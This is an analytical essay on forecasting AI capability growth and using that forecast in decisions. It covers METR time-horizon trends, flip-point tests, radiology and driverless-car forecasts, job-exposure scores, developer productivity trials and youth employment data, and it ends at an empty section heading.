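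Errors in the starting value matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true horizon today is 12 hours instead of 27, and the doubling time is 3.6 months, models will reach any given horizon a little over four months later than the table implies.

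The last row belongs in the range even though METR has seen no sign of the growth slowing, because Bengio and colleagues treat a plateau before 2030 as plausible and analysts can't rule it out. The row is useful even to people who think a plateau unlikely. If a hospital's plan makes sense with 27-hour models, its managers don't need to settle the argument about doubling times, but if it works only with 270-hour models, the plan depends on further growth and they should know that. An analyst can include the row without giving it the same probability as the others.

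The formula holds d constant, so it still freezes the rate of growth. An analyst could let d shrink, but small changes then have extreme effects. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling times add up to 36 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in three years. No real process does that, so the assumption must fail before then, but the formula doesn't show when. METR compared fits in March 2025 and found that an accelerating curve of this kind matched the data much less well than steady doubling.

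### Tasks that models cannot yet do

All of these projections start from something models can already do to some degree. Erdil accepts that extrapolation often works well for such tasks, but argues that it fails for tasks where current systems score close to zero. With no trend to extend, forecasters tend to imagine future systems as current ones that make fewer mistakes.

Erdil's examples come from economics and business. In a 2013 study of how easily computers could take over different jobs, Frey and Osborne wrote that what computers can do depends on whether a programmer can write rules for every contingency. Deep learning made that false within a few years, because neural networks learn things from data that nobody knows how to write down. Economists then began to describe AI systems as "prediction machines", which suited the classifiers and forecasting tools of the 2010s but did not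 fit language and image generators well. A table of what AI could do, published by Andrew Ng in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016, did not include programming, mathematics, image generation, reading comprehension or question answering, the abilities that seemed most important nine years later.

For tasks that AI cannot do yet, Erdil proposes reasoning from the human brain, which performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. A person lives about a billion seconds by age 30, so about 10^24 operations of training should be enough for any mental task a person can do, given a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Frontier models passed 10^24 FLOP around 2023 but still could not do everything people can, so Erdil concludes that they lack such an algorithm.

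Erdil next estimates how much computing it will take to find one. The upper limit is 10^45 FLOP, a generous bound on all the useful computation that evolution could have performed. The lower limit is what AI developers have used so far, between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP. Erdil treats every power of ten between the two limits as equally likely. If developers multiply their total by 1,000 before 2030, they cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten. That gives a chance of 16% to 20%, which Erdil halves to about 10% to allow for errors in the model. Erdil adds that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

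The calculation is only as reliable as its upper limit. If the search needs at most 10^35 FLOP, the same thousandfold increase covers 3 out of 5 to 9 powers of ten, and the chance before halving rises to between 33% and 60%. Nobody knows which limit is closer to the truth. The method is therefore a weak way to estimate dates, but it does show that human-level performance on a mental task is physically possible with existing hardware, which is a good reply to anyone who says that AI can never do it.

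It does somewhat better at predicting the order in which abilities arrive. Erdil expected AI to reach human level in scientific reasoning before perception and movement, because evolution has had far longer to refine the latter. The large advances in mathematics since then fit that expectation. They also fit another explanation Erdil mentions, which does not rely on a comparison with the brain, that AI improves fastest where developers can easily check whether an answer is right. The poor results on METR's judgment tasks favor this second explanation, since designing an evaluation is scientific work but hard to score.

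### Trends and their causes

A common objection to extrapolation is that a trend proves little without a causal explanation. Time horizons could grow steadily just because developers fix each model's most frequent failures first and only later reach the rarer ones that spoil only long tasks. The trend would stay smooth as long as the fixes kept coming, and an analyst could not tell from it when they would run out. Analysts who rely on the trend should therefore explain what has been driving it and how long that can last.

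The best-supported explanation for the acceleration since 2024 is the combination of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed steady progress throughout. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these, so the lack of acceleration there fits the explanation. The effects of reinforcement learning, reasoning and inference compute are still hard to separate because all three grew within the same few months.

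This explanation can support a forecast of slower growth. When GPT-5 was new, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that the computing used for reinforcement learning was quickly catching up with that used for pretraining. Once it caught up, growth would return to its earlier rate, and the fast period would have put capability less than a year ahead of the older trend. METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months suggests that the fast period has lasted longer than the paper expected, though it could still end.

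A newer dispute concerns how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found the models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. If so, faster progress produces better AI systems for research, which speed up progress again. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

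The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that anything is compounding. Each company's ECI trend became about twice as steep only once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, in which case there is no reason to expect another doubling. In a comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a similar account of OpenAI's loss, in which the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and the research from that period then reached its models all at once.

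Past data cannot yet distinguish between these accounts, which predict different things for 2027. Under compounding, the pace would clearly increase again, while under catching up it would hold steady or slow. Until the results are in, a careful range includes both possibilities.

### How past forecasts did

The broadest test of capability forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. On the questions that had come due by 2025, both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had estimated a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had estimated 8.6%. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. Both groups had also underestimated progress on benchmarks. The tournament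 had only a few AI questions, and one burst of progress could make forecasters miss all of them, so the result is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the number of participants suggests.

Extrapolating from the trend in 2025 also gave too low an estimate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) projected that, if the trend of the previous six years continued, models would carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade. The best model's time horizon was then about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to roughly 7 hours by November 2026, but METR reported 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but it implies a doubling time of a little over four months. If a month of work is 167 hours, models would reach it around September 2027 at the current pace, or by mid-2028 at the older one.

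*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, depicts AI research accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Mowshowitz reads METR's findings on Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario, but Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths at 80% reliability are more than 100 times what OpenAI and Google observe internally. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz is comparing the speed of AI progress and Naam is comparing how much real work a model can reliably finish. On this short record, forecasts of test results have tended to be too low, while forecasts of finished work based on test results have been too high.

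### A projection for text-based work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure progress on ordinary jobs directly. They took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations, and kept those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. People with experience in the job rated answers from more than 40 models. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it as minimally sufficient without edits.

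Models' success rate on three- to four-hour tasks rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025, according to an estimate based on more than 17,000 ratings. If that pace continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029.

Task length mattered much less in the study by Mertens and colleagues than in METR's tests. Where models succeeded 60% of the time, making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by less than eight percentage points. As a result, the same improvement can sound fast or slow depending on how it is measured. The length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months, close to METR's figure, but the failure rate takes 2.4 to 3.2 years to halve. At that pace, a failure rate of 35% in late 2025 would still be 11% to 15% in late 2029. Mertens and colleagues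 expect almost flawless work to take several years beyond that, longer than someone who saw only the 3.8-month figure might expect.

They call the projection an upper bound because computing power, hardware and algorithms could all improve more slowly than they have. It is an upper bound only if progress does not accelerate, since the calculation extends the pace of 2024 and 2025. The percentages cover only text-based tasks that GPT-4 had already judged suitable, so they are not shares of jobs that AI could take over. Employers may also adopt the technology long after models can do the work.

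## Testing whether growth would change the conclusion

A range of growth paths matters only if some of them would change the conclusion. To find out, an analyst can look for the flip point, the level of capability at which the conclusion stops being true. The test has three steps:

1. Write the conclusion as a comparison, such as "the tool costs more than it saves", and find the capability at which the two sides are equal.
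2. Set the date when the decision expires, meaning when the people who made it can cheaply change course.
3. Check which growth paths reach the flip point before that date.

Suppose a plan fails once models can do well-specified tasks that take a person 100 hours. Starting from a time horizon of 27 hours, models would reach that point in about 7 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 13 months if it doubles every seven, and 23 months if it doubles every twelve. A one-year commitment is at risk only at the fastest of these rates, while a two-year commitment fails at all three unless progress is slower still or stops.

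If no plausible growth path reaches the capability level that would change the conclusion within the period it covers, the analyst can use today's capability and explain why. If every plausible path reaches that level, the conclusion is wrong for that period. If only some do, the analyst should say that the conclusion holds only if capability stays below that level.

### Unaffected, different in size, or reversed

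The invented study of housing benefit decisions, in which GPT-4o mini was right 71% of the time, can illustrate all three results. Suppose a caseworker needs 60 minutes to decide an application alone and 38 minutes to check an AI draft, and starts again from scratch if the draft is wrong. The average time per application is then

minutes = 38 + 60 × e

where e is the share of drafts that are wrong. With e at 29%, the average is 55.4 minutes, a saving of just under 8%.

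If the law requires an official to approve every decision, the office cannot let software issue decisions alone. More capable software would not change that conclusion, because the requirement applies whatever the software's error rate. A change in the law could, so the analyst should follow legislation rather than benchmarks.

The amount of time saved does change. A model that got 5% of drafts wrong would bring the average down to 41 minutes and raise the saving to 32%. Even a perfect model would save only 37%, since the caseworker would still spend 38 minutes checking. AI saves time at each of these error rates, but a manager who planned staffing around an 8% saving could end up with far too many people.

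Higher accuracy can reverse the advice on whether to buy the tool. If the license and training cost as much as nine minutes of a caseworker's time per application, the office should not buy the tool at 71% accuracy, because it saves less than five minutes. Buying becomes worthwhile at about 78% accuracy. Adding a calculator or using the stronger GPT-4o might have raised accuracy that far in March 2025, so the office should rerun the 200 applications on a current model before it debates how capability might grow.

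The 38 minutes of checking also depend on the tool's capability. A tool that showed which payslip each figure came from might cut checking to 15 minutes, which would raise the maximum saving from 37% to 75%. An analyst who varied only the error rate would miss this possible gain.

### When today's capability is the right basis

Some questions about AI don't require a forecast of its progress. A clinic that wants a transcription tool for the next three months should test the tools it can buy now. If a patient sues over a tumor that a program missed, the court needs to know what the version used for the scan could do, and later improvements are irrelevant.

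An analysis can also reasonably be based on today's capability when organizations, laws or customers set the pace of adoption. In a review of labor research, the think tank Brookings points out that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data because businesses had to adapt first. It also warns that findings about current models could quickly become obsolete. An analyst who relies on slow adoption therefore has to identify what is slowing it and ask whether better AI would remove the obstacle.

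*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same calendar week a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that edit code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. With all three, developers worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions of a program).

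Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows the effect:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

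A is the amount of code, H is the human effort of reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1. Raising A to 2.8, which matches the 180% increase in commits, raises output by 24%. Unlimited code would raise output by only 26%.

Faster coding alone would therefore add little. But the 0.25 figure describes the tools of 2022 to 2026, and keeping it fixed until 2030 would be another frozen capability assumption. Demirer and colleagues write that the constraint could loosen if models produce code that needs less review or take over later stages. It may already be loosening somewhat, since code completion alone raised releases by 10% and the full set of tools raised them by 30%. Anyone forecasting software output should therefore look for the flip point in review and release.

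Customers can also be an obstacle. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them, and the data cannot show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where customer demand matters less.

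### Hinton and the radiologists

Analysts can also make the opposite error and assume growth or adoption that does not arrive. In the best-known case, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

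Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists, according to an estimate by the economist Christoph Herpfer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions that year, according to figures quoted by Gans, an economist who attended Hinton's talk. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that employment in radiology will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

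Some figures in the debate over Hinton's prediction about radiologists concern a different job. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a commentary by Jones (2026) with Patrick O'Donnell, describes a shortage of about 600 technologists, who operate the scanners, in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Hinton was right about AI's capability on some narrow tasks. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the 2017 model CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But that result covers one disease on one type of image, and Slashdot's summary of the article, *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, reports that models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at a different hospital. Progress on difficult scans took longer. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested general-purpose models on 50 hard cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly,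 trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its score is weak evidence about today's models, but it counts against Hinton's five-year forecast for general-purpose AI.

The larger mistake was to infer from better image reading that hospitals would need no new radiologists. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Hinton said in 2025 that his prediction had been only about image analysis. Slashdot reports that radiologists spend 36% of their time reading images and the rest on work such as seeing patients, teaching and administration. Demand for their work also grew, with caseloads rising 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made imaging faster and cheaper.

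These two numbers give a rough flip point. If the number of scans rises by 25% and the rest of the work rises with it, AI has to eliminate about 56% of reading time before hospitals need fewer radiologists than at the start. Even if AI did all the reading, hospitals would still need 80% as many radiologists for the remaining work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one company's software saves close to an hour per shift by writing the conclusions of reports. In an eight-hour shift, that is about 12% of working time, short of the 20% needed to reach the flip point.

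The forecast also left out regulation. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. People disagree about how much this rule matters now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", but argues that the technology isn't ready. If Katz is right, a change in the payment rules could reduce demand for radiologists without further progress in AI.

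Strong demand for radiologists since 2016 is only weak evidence that their jobs will be safe in the long run. A medical student choosing a specialty in 2026 needs a forecast that runs into the 2050s, because specialist training in radiology takes five or six years and a career lasts decades after that. Herpfer expects most jobs to be reasonably secure in the medium run "as long as" AI does not become able to do everything a person can. That condition is a flip point, a level of capability at which the conclusion would change, but it is vague.

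### Driverless cars

Forecasts about driverless cars failed more because they overestimated capability. In a 2016 essay, *The Third Transportation Revolution*, Lyft co-founder John Zimmer predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. That same year, Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel in ride services by 2021. None of this happened on time, and in 2022 Ford gave up on Argo AI, the company it had backed to build the technology.

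Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has come closest to what they described. In November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers.

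On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

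Regulation cannot explain most of the original delay. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, so at least one state allowed them before the 2021 deadlines passed. The forecasters underestimated how long cars would take to handle unusual situations without help, and construction closures still cause trouble. They also misjudged adoption, because an operator has to buy vehicles, build depots and prepare for each new city even after the technology works.

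Regulation and public acceptance matter more now that the cars do well on city streets. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) mention resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans" as an example of people protecting the status quo and holding back progress. That may be fair for some city bans, but California's freeway order followed driving errors. Anyone who concluded from the missed deadlines of 2021 that driverless taxis would never work was also wrong.

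### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the most developed argument for slow adoption. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they reject the picture of AI as akin to a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In their account, a new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. That change can take decades, partly because hospitals and other high-risk users need evidence that a system is safe. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

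The argument does not depend on frozen capability. In their November 2026 post announcing a new research nonprofit, Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly. They expect human and organizational change to determine how quickly it has effects, and they want to speed up some of that change. For instance, if clinical trials limit how fast AI can deliver new drugs, they want to ask how to make trials faster, whereas others treat the limit as the end of the discussion. They also see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

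The radiology case and the software study both support this view. But as with any trend, the causes of a historical rate of adoption may not last. Critics such as oliviahelens also respond in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI may be too different from earlier technologies for the comparison to hold.

An electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself, but an AI agent may be able to do some of the work of reorganizing a company around AI. It could connect itself to the company's software, move the data, rewrite procedures and teach the staff. If adoption is slow because too few people can do this work, better AI would speed up its own spread, and decades of experience with motors and computers would be a poor guide. New companies built around AI could also take customers from those that are slow to change.

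This reply works better for technical obstacles than for others. An agent can install a scan-reading program, but it cannot make Medicare pay for the result, accept legal liability or give people more hours in which to try new apps. Agents also still fail at many tasks that take a person a few hours, as OpenAI's internal figures showed. An analyst can handle the disagreement by listing the obstacles to adoption in the case at hand and marking those an AI agent could remove. If most of the obstacles are technical, a forecast based on past diffusion rates is probably too slow.

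### Whether policy should wait for harm

Lawmakers face the same choice between relying on present evidence and planning for expected growth. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Its supporters worried mainly about models that did not exist yet. In response to the debate, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that "highly committal" policies need strong evidence of the risks they address, because a law based on a poor understanding of risk might do more harm than good. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that year and also called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

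Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that many who called for evidence-based policy seemed to mean that lawmakers should leave catastrophic risks alone until more was known. The statement by Bommasani and colleagues is more careful. They expect much more powerful and risky models in the near future, and they want testing, monitoring and early warning. They also propose a blueprint that would set out in advance how policy should respond to possible developments, including specific capabilities as well as demonstrated harms.

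In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and a system can work well until it fails badly, as the space shuttle Challenger did when it exploded on its tenth mission after nine successful ones. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used calls for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues note that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 statement had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they do not refute its argument.

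Their main proposal separates rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can justify delaying the first kind, such as a ban on certain uses. But they think weak evidence is a reason to adopt the second kind, which they call process regulation, because these rules produce the missing information. Their 15 suggestions include registering the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They answer the objection that this paperwork could lead to stricter laws later by arguing that it would do so only if the information persuaded policymakers.

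The two groups disagree less than the debate suggests, since Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency and thought a registry might help. A later article by Bommasani and others, which Stanford HAI summarizes, also asks policymakers to help build scientific consensus. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether research should come before regulation or whether regulation is needed to make the research possible.

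The flip-point test gives different results for different rules. Registration is cheap and useful on almost any growth path, so lawmakers can require it without first settling how fast AI will improve. However, Casper and colleagues call its costs negligible without measuring them, and a long list of reporting duties could be a real burden for a small developer. Whether a ban on releasing certain models does more good than harm, by contrast, depends on what those models can do. Waiting for observed harm before banning them is risky, since a clean record for today's models is not evidence about stronger ones, but a ban based on a forecast could repeat Hinton's mistake.

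The 2024 blueprint offers a middle option between these, because lawmakers could agree on the flip point before anyone knows when AI will reach it. Casper and colleagues are right that the statement's milestones are "unworkably vague". Such a rule works only if it names the capability, the test that measures it and the body that runs the test.

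## Reading studies of jobs and productivity

Applying the flip-point test to an occupation requires an estimate of how much of its work AI can do. Many analysts take theirs from exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They built the scores in four steps:

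1. They took 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks from the O*NET catalog.
2. They wrote a rubric. A task gets the label E1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. It gets E2 if that would take additional software built on the model, and E0 if neither would be enough.
3. The authors and a group of contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labeled general work activities and some of the tasks. An early version of GPT-4 labeled every task.
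4. They averaged the labels for each occupation, counting its core tasks twice as heavily as its supplemental ones.

The score that most later studies use is called β:

β = share of tasks labeled E1 + ½ × share labeled E2

Of the two other versions, α gives the lowest figure because it counts only E1 tasks, and ζ gives the highest because it counts both E1 and E2 tasks in full. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, two labeled E1, four E2 and four E0, then α is 0.2, β is 0.4 and ζ is 0.6.

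Using β, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. These estimates are based on judgments of short task descriptions, and nobody ran a model on the tasks. The human raters and GPT-4 chose the same label about two-thirds of the time. A high score doesn't mean a job will disappear, because the rubric doesn't distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one.

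### The 2023 model inside the score

The rubric told raters to imagine OpenAI's most powerful language model, which it described as handling about 2,000 words at a time and having no information about the past year. It also described a separate image system that could not accept video or read exact measurements from a picture. Summarizing a longer document or looking up current facts therefore counted as E2. Chatbots now do both without extra software, so many of those tasks would be E1 today. If all four E2 tasks in the example became E1, β would rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

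ζ would stay at 0.6, because it already gives full credit for software that people might build around the model. It would rise only if AI could speed up tasks that the raters had labeled E0, such as one that depends on reading measurements from a drawing. So even the most generous version of the score allows for better software but not for a better model.

Eloundou and colleagues made no prediction about how fast the technology would develop, and warned that new capabilities could change which tasks seemed out of reach. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, trace how the Eloundou ratings spread into later research and policy work, often without these warnings. They put the rise in frontier capability since GPT-4 at 26% on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Percentages mean little on that index, but the rise is about 33 points, more than one and a half times the distance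 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a November 2026 study of AI exposure and working conditions, still uses GPT-4's β ratings from 2023 as its main measure of exposure to language models. Daron Acemoglu's forecast of economic growth also uses exposure scores.

In a 2026 report on the labor market, Anthropic used β as a measure of "theoretical capability" and compared it with what people actually do with its model, Claude. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were within reach of a language model according to β, while Claude's observed use covered 33%. Anthropic concluded that AI is "far from reaching its theoretical capability" and expected use to grow until it covers all the tasks within reach. But the set of tasks within reach should be growing too, as models improve. Near the end of the report, Anthropic mentions that the β ratings could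 be updated, to the extent that they reflect models from early 2023.

The old ratings also affect Anthropic's figure for actual use. A task counts as covered only if the 2023 raters considered it feasible, so a task labeled E0 scores zero however often people use Claude for it. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), this rule excludes about 44% of tasks. The effect has probably been small so far, because only 3% of the Claude use Anthropic observed was for tasks the raters had ruled out. It would grow if AI learned to do new kinds of work that the raters had considered infeasible, because the measure would not count them.

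Anthropic used the 2023 exposure scores to build its measure of observed exposure, which gives those scores an advantage when researchers test a new score against that measure. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents an index that researchers can re-estimate as AI changes. Its best version has a correlation of 0.686 with Anthropic's measure, compared with 0.640 for the 2023 scores. Because of the older scores' advantage, this small difference may understate the improvement.

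### Rating the tasks again

Giving the old rubric to a new model does not solve the problem. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and others in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 applied the rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 depending on the model. The models came out within months of one another, so growth in capability cannot explain much of the difference. Their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

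A different rubric can produce more agreement among models. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning. Three recent models rated 17,951 combinations of occupation and task, and their average scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. This agreement means the result depends less on which model does the rating, although the models may share the same errors about a job.

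*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) keeps the four original labels, including a separate one for image capabilities, but redefines them for the AI agents of 2026. Dominski and Lee, whose work Lund and colleagues also review, rated occupations at five stages of capability, from narrow machine learning to agents. Ratings at several stages are more useful for a forecast than a single updated score, which will also go out of date. An analyst can use them to see which occupations would become exposed at the next stage and check whether that changes the conclusion.

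A study that only sorts jobs into more and less exposed groups can use an old score, as long as the order of the jobs has stayed roughly the same. Multiplying β by a number of workers to estimate how many jobs AI could affect is riskier, because the result depends on the level of the score, which reflects what AI could do in 2023.

### METR's developer trials

Exposure scores rest on guesses about how much time AI would save. A randomized trial measures the effect on time, but only for the tools people use during the trial. In the 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, the 16 programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The tasks averaged two hours and came from large software projects that the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with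 AI features.

The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. The result covers tools from February to June 2025, used by people who already knew the code very well. It provides little evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues wrote that better prompts or software around the same models might have produced a speedup.

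METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. The 18% speedup came from the returning developers. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time with AI, and the interval ran from 15% less to 9% more. METR reports these results as changes in time, so they appear as −18% and −4%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the estimate for the original group as "essentially unchanged". The reviewers seem to have missed the minus sign, since the estimate went from 19% slower to 18% faster.

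More developers refused to take part in the second experiment than in the first because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time for 30 out of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 15%. If developers hold back 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps, the average saving on the remaining 80 is only about 6%.

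METR lists other problems too. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. Others were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR therefore believes the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. That belief rests partly on what developers told the researchers, and the first trial found that developers can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster. Their refusal to work without AI is stronger evidence that they value it, though some may simply enjoy using it.

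Neither trial can provide an estimate for 2027, and comparing them does not isolate the effect of better models, because the developers had also gained practice and chose their tasks differently. The finding that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them will probably hold for longer than either estimate, so analysts should be careful with surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves. Even an accurate measure of time saved on tasks can overstate the gain in finished products, as Demirer and colleagues found for software releases.

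### Employment in 2026

Employment records show what happened after real companies adopted AI or decided not to. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at companies that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

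They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

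The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their own work. That pattern fits an effect of AI better than an effect of higher interest rates or remote work. The gap also persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology companies.

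They still do not claim that AI caused it. The gap between the groups shrinks when they account for how much education an occupation requires, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. The education result could mean either that something else has hurt graduates' job prospects or that AI affects graduates most because it is good at what they learn from books.

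Evidence from other countries is mixed. Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak market for young workers explains at least part of the fall. Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, but it found that the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations had dropped by about 14% since 2022, a barely statistically significant result.

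Brynjolfsson and colleagues also rely on exposure scores, sorting occupations mainly by GPT-4's ratings from 2023 and by data on Claude's use released in March 2025. If AI agents can now do much of a job that was rated less exposed, and companies hire fewer young people for it as a result, employment in the comparison group falls too and the measured gap understates the effect of AI. They got similar results with several other exposure measures, so this has probably not distorted the main finding much yet.

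### Why employment data lag behind AI

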